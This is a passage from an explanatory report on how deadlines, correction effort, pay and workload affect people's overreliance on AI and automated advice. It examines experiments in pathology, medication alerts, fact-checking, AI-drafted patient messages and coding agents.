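Across all participants, break-even accuracy rose from about 31% to 53%. People became much better at catching the chatbot's errors, but they also became better at the puzzles, so the chatbot had to be more accurate to help them. A higher override rate therefore doesn't show that people gain more from the AI.

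### Ten seconds per microscope image

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only if the share is high enough. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation that matters for treatment. Pathologists normally make the estimate by eye, because counting cells takes too long.

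In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images, this time seeing an AI system's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The system was a real cell detector, accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the others. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues analyzed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

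The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. Without the countdown, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI. The countdown's effect on experts working alone was significant only in a one-sided test. The data also don't establish that the AI helped more under time pressure.

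Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led an expert to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a wrong expert. On these counts, the AI caused nine more wrong classifications than it prevented, even though it reduced the average error. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold might therefore benefit less from the AI than the lower average error suggests.

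The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Experts who were initially right and then received wrong advice must have given in to it at a higher rate. Comparing the 7% with the roughly 75% in the chatbot experiment therefore doesn't show that experts are ten times as resistant to bad advice.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who puts a sample at 27% one week could easily put it at 23% two weeks later. Because every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, familiarity with the task could also explain part of the improvement. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how large these effects were.

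Of the 38 harmful switches, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it, out of 280 estimates each. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of time pressure. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent allows a difference of about four percentage points in either direction, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11%, or lowered it to 3%, without the experiment showing it reliably.

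The harmful switches did seem to be worse under time pressure. The experts' average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the gap could well be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically.

There is better evidence that experts moved closer to the AI's estimates when they had less time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, this would raise the expert's final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%. Such a small shift would rarely move a sample across the threshold, which may be why the number of harmful switches didn't change.

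The experts followed good advice more closely than bad advice. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have recognized many of the AI's errors, although someone whose first estimate was unusually bad would probably have come closer to the truth the second time even without the AI's advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less overall.

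### Advice already on the screen

An earlier pair of experiments found a clearer rise in overreliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best medicine earned half credit. The timer showed a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer.

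In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. Those who saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle accepted 51% of its flawed recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant. Once people had worked with the timer, they stayed fast after it disappeared, so the blocks without it were a poor comparison and the design probably hid some of the timer's effect.

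In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it. Among those who saw the advice together with the puzzle, acceptance of flawed recommendations rose from 41% without the timer to 59% with it. Among those who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, it rose from 36% to 44%. But it fell from 50% to 44% in a third group, who got a random mix of both formats and puzzles without advice.

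For people who saw the advice first, the average score fell only from 77% to 74%, despite the 18-point rise in overreliance. The AI's recommendations were flawed in 40% of the puzzles, so the rise affected about 7% of all puzzles, and some of those still earned half credit. Without AI, the average score fell from 66% to 51%.

With the timer, these people also took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. At that pace, they would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16, and their total score would rise from about 12 to 22. If the goal is to treat as many patients as possible, the timer helped. In a clinic where one wrong prescription can outweigh several correct ones written quickly, the same behavior could do harm. So we can't tell from the increase in overreliance alone whether a timer helps or harms.

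### Why deadlines don't always increase reliance

Other research on time pressure is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer didn't consistently increase their reliance on the advice, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

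One explanation is that people in a hurry settle for whichever answer is quickest to get. In the alien puzzles, the AI's recommendation was already on the screen, so accepting it was the quickest option. In Cao's study, people who had to reconsider quickly already had an answer of their own, so keeping it was easiest. To use the chatbot, Shaw and Nave's participants had to open it, ask a question and read the reply within 30 seconds, which for many people would be slower than writing down the first number that came to mind. This would explain why they used the chatbot no more often with the time limit than without it.

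Padmakumar and colleagues' findings on programmers also fit this explanation. Letting an AI tool write code is usually much faster than writing it by hand, and programmers with one hour reused more of the tool's output than those with four. But in the alien experiment, overreliance also rose somewhat among people who had answered first, which the explanation would not predict. Researchers could test the explanation directly by varying how long the advice takes to appear while keeping the deadline the same.

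Deadlines also tend to make unaided work worse. The table shows results with and without AI in three experiments. Lower figures are better for the pathologists. The table leaves out the first alien experiment because its blocks without a timer were a poor comparison. In that experiment, people working alone scored about the same with the timer (59%) as without it (58%).

| Experiment | Alone, no limit | Alone, limit | With AI, no limit | With AI, limit |
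|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot puzzles, accuracy | 46.9% | 32.6% | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Alien puzzles, advice shown first, average score | 66% | 51% | 77% | 74% |
| Tumor cells, average error in points | 13.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 12.2 |

In all three, people working alone did worse when time was short. Even with the deadline, people did better with the AI than without it, as in the first alien experiment. So a manager who sees hurried staff catch fewer AI errors can't conclude that they would do better without the AI, because they might make even more errors of their own.

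### A timed puzzle and a busy job

A countdown on every item is an unusual deadline. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure because they have many samples to get through. A pathologist with 60 samples and an hour can spend 20 seconds on each easy one and save several minutes for a doubtful one. A limit of ten seconds per image prevents this, so the experiment could overstate the harm time pressure does to someone who knows which cases need a check. It could also understate the harm to someone who spends too long on the early cases and has to rush the last ones.

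The chatbot was also wrong more often than most employers would accept. Without the hidden instructions, it would presumably have solved most of the puzzles, and following it would usually have been right. In the flight-task experiments, people often monitored software less well when it was more reliable. Staff whose AI tool is wrong once in a hundred cases may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than Shaw and Nave's participants did, but make far fewer mistakes overall. Seven puzzles are also too few to learn how far to trust a tool, whereas someone at work may use one for months.

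Checking advice at work also differs from checking it in the two puzzle experiments, where everything people needed was on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues note that many real decisions depend on prior knowledge. A doctor or an accountant may also have to open another record, call a colleague or wait for a test result. A deadline of a few minutes could rule out such checks, while someone solving a puzzle can still try some arithmetic in 30 seconds. But people at work can sometimes ask for more time.

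People often have to keep using work they did in a hurry, unlike their answers to a puzzle. After the programming task, Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their program worked. Those who had left more of the work to AI tended to understand their program less, although some who relied on AI heavily to learn about unfamiliar techniques understood theirs well. A developer who accepts code unread to meet a deadline may take longer to find a fault in it later, and an experiment that ends at the deadline would not measure that extra time.

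## Effort and pay: correcting AI readings of company reports

A deadline limits how much time people have for checking. An employer can also change how much work it takes to correct the AI, or how much people earn by being right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied both in one large experiment.

The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each suggestion as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 is a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 comes from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were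 wrong.

Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while the others only had to click. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, for accuracy in the top 10%. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these conditions. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Nobody worked without suggestions, so the experiment has no unaided baseline.

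### Having to type the right figure

People who had to type the right figure corrected the AI less often than people who only had to click. They accepted more wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about mental shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that also accounted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent.

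Because four suggestions were wrong and three were right, accuracy could rise by two points despite more missed errors only if the rate of needless corrections fell by about five points or more. One likely reason for such a fall is that a person with a vague suspicion can click "incorrect" but must find a better figure before typing one. This extra work probably discouraged bad corrections as well as good ones.

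People typed after checking, so the typing added to the effort of correcting an error, not of finding it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, people look less hard for errors that are tiresome to fix. People may also find an error and leave it uncorrected. Survey researchers see a similar problem when respondents learn that some answers lead to follow-up questions and start avoiding those answers. The number of corrections alone can't show whether people searched less or left errors they found uncorrected.

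### A small bonus and some very hard tables

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of mistake. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible person, for about nine minutes' work on the tables. Anyone who didn't expect to reach the top 10% had no financial reason to try harder.

Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was too hard for some of them. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which figures count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For one table, only 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion; recognizing that it was right required knowing two different ways to calculate emissions from electricity.

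Random guessing would be right half the time, so most people must have misunderstood these tables in the same way. More time with them would help only if it led people to understand the rules. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. In the statistical model, however, slower people were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but made more needless corrections.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference. Beck and colleagues don't mention giving participants feedback after every decision, as Strickland and colleagues did with their students, so a participant who missed the first three errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

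### When skepticism helps

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Skeptics were more accurate overall than people with a more favorable view of AI, who accepted more wrong suggestions, although skeptics rejected more suggestions in general, including correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, but men were also more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger people.

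The skeptics' advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose skeptics catch an extra 10% of its errors but also reject an extra 5% of its correct suggestions. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in this experiment, skeptics are 3.6 percentage points more accurate. When one in 20 is wrong, they are about 4 points less accurate. They are more accurate only if more than a third of the suggestions are wrong, so skeptics may not be the best reviewers for an employer with a reliable AI.

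In the 2025 version of their paper, Beck, Eckman and colleagues wrote that people who favored automation showed "dangerous overreliance". In the journal version (2026), they wrote only that these people accepted incorrect suggestions more often. The findings on extra work and the bonus stayed the same.

### Losing money for wrong answers

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tied much more money to each answer. They asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlighted words that the AI associated with genuine or fake reviews, and a third read a short justification by ChatGPT.

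Everyone earned $0.50 for each right answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, which raised the difference in earnings between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. Haduong and Smith expected the threat of a loss to make people better at telling good advice from bad.

People took the threat seriously, spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. They may also have become easier to mislead. Among people who were right at first and then got wrong advice, the share who kept their answer fell by 6% in the group without explanations and by 8% in the group with ChatGPT's justifications, but did not fall in the group with highlighted words. Only the 8% drop was statistically significant. These estimates are rough because each person had only about two such cases at each level of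 stakes.

The extra time probably didn't help because the reviews contained little useful evidence. People working alone judge about 55% of them correctly, hardly better than chance. ChatGPT's justifications didn't provide independent evidence either, since Haduong and Smith had asked it to defend whichever verdict the AI gave.

Haduong and Smith's results therefore don't support their prediction that the threat of a loss would improve people's use of AI advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of a loss from the effect of higher stakes, because it had no condition in which people could gain an extra $0.80 for a right answer.

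### Why money helps in some tasks

Pay also had little effect in an experiment where people could use web searches. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The researchers looked at sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments, including the one in which Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback.

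| Task | Extra pay | Feedback during the task | Effect on people with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot puzzles | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | After every puzzle | Overrode 42% of wrong advice instead of 20% |
| Company reports | £0.75 for the top 10% | None described | No meaningful effect |
| Hotel reviews | Loss of $0.80 per wrong answer | None after practice | Took longer, about as accurate |
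| Fact-checking | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | None described | No significant change in accuracy |

Feedback fits this pattern, because the only clear improvement came in the experiment that gave people feedback, though that experiment always combined it with pay. For the hotel reviews, feedback would help little unless people could learn from it what a fake review looks like.

Another possible reason is that people can't always find the errors, however hard they try. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort leads to better work. More effort could improve work on the puzzles, because people could check an answer with simple arithmetic, but not on the hotel reviews or the company reports whose rules people had misunderstood. Jain and colleagues also cite *Explanations Can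 Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* as evidence that higher pay can reduce overreliance, but the AI's errors in that research could be easy to see. In one experiment, people who got the clearest type of explanation accepted, on average, none of the AI's wrong answers.

The fact-checking results fit this explanation less well. On sentences that the AI fact-checker had misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. This increase was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that more effort could uncover some of the errors. Yet people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed its errors about as much with the bonus as without it. Perhaps a well-argued verdict made further searching seem unnecessary. The target of 80% may also have discouraged people, who averaged 67% when working alone without a bonus.

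The effort of correcting the AI doesn't explain why pay didn't help. If having to type the right figure had stopped the bonus from working in the company-report experiment, the bonus should have helped people who only had to click. Beck and colleagues tested for such interactions between conditions and found none that meaningfully changed their results. Pay also didn't improve accuracy on hotel reviews, where correcting the AI's answer took almost no work.

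The small, unlikely bonus could explain the result for the company reports, but not for the hotel reviews, where the money led people to spend more time. The experiments suggest that pay can increase effort, but that effort improves accuracy only when people have evidence they can use.

### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer could also pay directly for independent work. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's label for each image or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another group earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. The third group earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen the label themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

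| Measure | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced recorded reliance but hardly changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but 60 people per group are normally too few to detect such small differences. People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer images, so they got about 15 right each, compared with about 16 for people with ordinary pay.

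Some people claimed the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's label. People did this in 45% of cases when every image carried a bonus, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some may have reached the same answer as the AI on their own, but several admitted they did it for the money. An employer who rewards staff for not accepting AI advice may therefore get less recorded reliance without much more checking.

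The targeted bonus seemed more useful on images that people usually classify better than the AI does, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. An employer using such a bonus would need an AI whose stated confidence is a good indicator of when it is wrong.

### Raising the stakes or reducing the effort

In both Holstein and colleagues' formula for when people accept AI advice and Huang and colleagues' model, halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the stakes. At work, the two changes may have different effects. A manager who declares a task important raises its stakes, at least if staff believe the declaration has consequences. They may then spend more time on the task and less time on their other work. But as with the hotel reviews, the extra time won't improve accuracy if they still lack the evidence or knowledge to find errors. Making that evidence easier to get reduces the effort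 of checking and can leave more time for other tasks.

Jain and colleagues told all their participants why fact-checking mattered and asked them to put quality before quantity. They also warned those with AI assistance that the AI could be wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed many of its errors. Every group got such messages, so we can't tell how much they helped, but they didn't prevent overreliance.

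Giving people evidence worked better than the bonus alone, which raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, not a significant improvement. When the AI showed search results and relevant quotations but no reasoning or verdict, accuracy rose to 73.3%. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so people could compare a sentence with its sources without searching for them. But once people had improved at the task through practice, the evidence no longer raised their accuracy.

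To make reporting an error less work, Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge the AI's suggestions and others correct the rejected ones. The first group would then have no reason to accept a wrong suggestion just to avoid typing. But in their experiment, people who only had to click also rejected more correct suggestions, and the second group would have to handle those too.

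## Prescribers under cognitive load and their drug-safety alerts

Many doctors prescribe on a computer that warns them when a drug could harm the patient, for example by interacting with another drug. The doctor can cancel the prescription, override the warning, or look the drug up before deciding. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that harm from drugs causes 2.4% to 3.6% of hospital admissions, and that 69% of these cases are preventable.

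Prescribers can often reach the evidence they need to find an AI's errors with one click, unlike people in some of the experiments on pay, who tried harder but lacked that evidence. Lyell and colleagues gave this kind of access to 120 medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, in a prescribing experiment. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients. Every patient had a list of drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The alert software was off for three patients and correctly warned of the dangerous drug for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead.

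Students could open a drug's page in a standard handbook at any time, and the page contained what they needed to judge whether the drug was safe. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against the handbook. The team analyzed this experiment in three papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2019, so the papers aren't independent evidence.

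### Wrong alerts were worse than no alerts

| Alerts | Dangerous drug prescribed | Safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students did much worse on both kinds of mistake when the alerts were wrong than when they had none. The baseline is sound because the same students did the same task with and without the software. Correct alerts prevented most dangerous prescriptions, but students overrode some of these alerts, often because the drug treated the patient's condition or the patient was already taking it.

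Whether such software helps overall depends on how often it is right and which mistakes count. If only dangerous prescriptions count, it must be right for (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3), or 41%, of patients to break even, meaning that students do as well with it as without it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, students made 56.5 mistakes per 100 patients without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones, so the software must be right for 67% of patients to break even. When switched on, it was wrong for half of the patients. On average, students therefore prescribed slightly fewer dangerous drugs with the software than without it (43% against 49%), but made more mistakes in total (78 per 100 patients against 57).

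These students had heard, incorrectly, that the alerts were highly accurate. Prescribers who knew how inaccurate the alerts were might have caught more of the errors.

### Students checked alerts more than silence

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) counted how often students opened the handbook page for the dangerous drug. They excluded scenarios with interruptions, so their error rates differ slightly from those above.

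| Alerts | Opened the dangerous drug's page | Prescribed it after opening the page | Prescribed it without opening the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the software was wrong, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug, and students rarely looked that drug up. But they opened the page for 48.9% of the safe drugs that had a false alert, so they were still checking, though mostly drugs that had an alert. The alert window linked directly to the drug's page, which probably encouraged this.

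Fewer lookups explain only part of the harm. Without alerts, students prescribed 47% of the dangerous drugs, missing the danger 35.4% of the time when they opened the drug's page and 57.5% when they didn't. If those two rates had stayed the same and students had opened the page 15.4% of the time, they would have prescribed 0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% = 54% of the dangerous drugs. They actually prescribed 77%. Much of the difference came from students who didn't open the page, because they missed the danger 83% of the time instead of 58%. Evidently, some students without alerts noticed dangers from their own knowledge, and students did this less when the software was on.

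This calculation is rough, since students may have opened a page because they already suspected the drug. Still, it suggests that counting lookups can miss much of the decline in vigilance.

Even among students who looked up a safe drug with a false alert, 45.9% withheld it, although the page they opened contradicted the alert. Some students in the capsule experiment made the same kind of mistake.

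### Longer lists and interruptions

The researchers raised the load in two ways. Some patients had eight drugs on their list and nine other details to consider, such as allergies and test results, instead of three of each. With other patients, the software interrupted students while they were viewing drug information and asked them to calculate a dose, which required them to find and remember three pieces of information. The table shows how often students prescribed the dangerous drug.

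| Scenario | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Three drugs, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

Neither kind of load significantly changed how often students made mistakes with wrong alerts, but longer lists reduced checking. Among students who opened the handbook, the share of time spent reading it fell from 33.6% with short lists to 19.5% with long ones. Students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds with a short list and 5 minutes 25 seconds with a long one, so they read for roughly a minute in both cases, or about 18 seconds per drug on short lists and 8 seconds on long ones.

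Less checking per drug didn't lead to more errors, which is puzzling. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two types of list didn't differ enough in difficulty, since students without alerts missed about as many dangerous drugs on either. The interruption may have done little harm because half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen, so students could easily resume them. The interruption also appeared only while students were viewing drug information, so 36 of the 120 never received it in the scenario without alerts. The researchers had to exclude them from that comparison, which probably removed many of the students who checked least.

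The experiment was also a weak test of workload, because students had no time limit and no other patients waiting. They still relied far too much on the alerts, so people can do this without being busy, but the experiment can't show how a busy ward would affect them.

In the 2018 analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that students who prescribed the dangerous drug had experienced a lower load than those who caught it. They found no such difference when students wrongly withheld safe drugs. Experienced load depends on people's effort as well as the task's demands, and students who left the checking to the software put in less effort. The lower load therefore doesn't mean that a demanding job protects people from overreliance.

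### Is the number of tasks or the difficulty of the check to blame?

Lyell and Coiera argued in their 2017 review that overreliance depends on how complicated the advice is to check. If so, having several tasks would matter because the complexity of checking adds up across them.

The experiment supports part of this argument. The students had only one task, but they relied heavily on the software. Checking the software meant reading a page and comparing it with the patient's details. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who had only the gauges to watch could check each one at a glance, and they caught failures very efficiently.

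Students didn't make more overreliance errors with longer drug lists, which is evidence against the idea that difficult checks cause overreliance. However, Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored worse when displays took more thought to read. Their simple displays marked where the danger zone began, while the harder ones showed raw numbers and people had to remember the critical values. That made each check harder. The longer drug lists may mainly have added more checks of the same kind, though students also had more patient details to compare with each page. Lyell and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goddard and others in which difficult cases made unaided decisions less accurate but didn't make people accept more wrong advice.

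Lack of knowledge could also explain the difference between gauges and drugs. Anyone can see that a pointer has left its normal range, but more than half of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. People who know little about a subject might defer to the software even when checking is easy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving experienced doctors and students the same alerts and varying how much work each check takes.

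### Alerts in working clinics

Doctors in real clinics often have the opposite problem of dismissing nearly every alert. Researchers call this "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, while the typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders.

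Clinicians who had more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe this as no effect of workload, but the number of visits per year is a poor measure of how busy a clinician is when an alert appears. Someone who works five days a week has more visits than someone who works two, even if their days are equally busy. The records had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

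Acceptance did fall with the number of reminders per visit, which is closer to workload as this report defines it. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. A typical clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19.4% of them, or 0.62 per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, a clinician would accept 0.57 per visit. So clinicians who got more reminders apparently didn't accept more of them in total, as one would expect if each visit left time for only a limited number. However, these are comparisons between clinicians, and those with more reminders may also have received less useful ones.

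Repeated alerts seem to have lowered acceptance further. About a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had received for the same patient that year. When the share of repeats among a clinician's reminders was five percentage points higher, acceptance was 10% lower. After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. This may often be reasonable, since the clinician has already considered the question, but it is risky if the patient's condition has changed.

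Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians stop noticing an alert as they get used to it. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Later in the season, more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, but the data better support the idea that clinicians get too many uninformative alerts.

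A task's priority when an alert appears may matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record. One said they open a record with a specific goal, and the task in the alert isn't a priority right then. The reminders in the New York clinics also usually appeared when clinicians opened a record.

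A low acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians failed to check. Ancker and colleagues couldn't tell which alerts deserved a response, and designers often tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology. That explanation would fit the idea that people defer more to software when they know less, but the difference in acceptance doesn't show which group made better decisions.

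The medical students followed most false alerts, while the clinicians overrode almost all alerts, true or false. The students had seen only a few alerts and had heard that they were highly accurate, whereas a typical clinician received about a thousand drug alerts a year. The students' most frequent mistake was overlooking dangers that produced no alert, and records of alerts can't show whether clinicians do the same. A doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts might still assume that a prescription without one is safe.

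### Approving replies that an AI has drafted

Many clinics now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor reviews each draft before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

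Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Counting edits as evidence of checking would therefore overestimate how carefully the doctors reviewed the drafts.

The article reports no comparison with doctors who wrote their own replies, so we don't know whether the drafts made doctors less accurate. Even if the doctors left all 14 sound drafts intact, they sent an acceptable reply at most 86% of the time, so the drafts did harm if the same doctors would have done better than that unaided. Five doctors recognized the emergency in the message about the sick child, and more might well have done so without a draft. The researchers suggest that overworked doctors are eager for any help, but the experiment apparently didn't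 vary their workload.

Afterwards, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts had reduced their mental workload, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These impressions are poor evidence of accuracy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

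*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics use few of the drafts, which nearly always need edits. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. Clinicians who discard most drafts have fewer chances to send an AI error, so the experiment by Biro and colleagues may overstate how many errors reach patients.

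But unused drafts also take time to read. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and notes that reviewing drafts may offset it. If clinicians used one draft in five and saved 20 seconds each time, spending five seconds reading each of the other four would cancel the gain.

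More recent evidence also suggests that checking these drafts takes a lot of work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI drafts with replies from healthcare professionals, based on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). The comparison estimates how much editing the drafts need, not how many errors doctors would miss. A long draft takes longer to check, so a doctor with a full inbox has more reason to skim it or to ignore it and write a reply from scratch.

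## Programmers reviewing more AI code than before

In the experiments so far, the extra workload came from other tasks, longer lists or a deadline. AI can also create extra workload by producing output faster than people can check it. Programmers are a good example because coding agents (AI systems that write and change code largely on their own) can produce far more code than a programmer could type, and because software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed it.

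A programmer who wants to change a company's software usually submits the change as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, comments on any problems and approves it before it is merged into the product's code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes large organizations where reviewers were already scarce when AI agents began proposing changes.

### A company that set out to double its output

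*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The official measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written code. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred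 across all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

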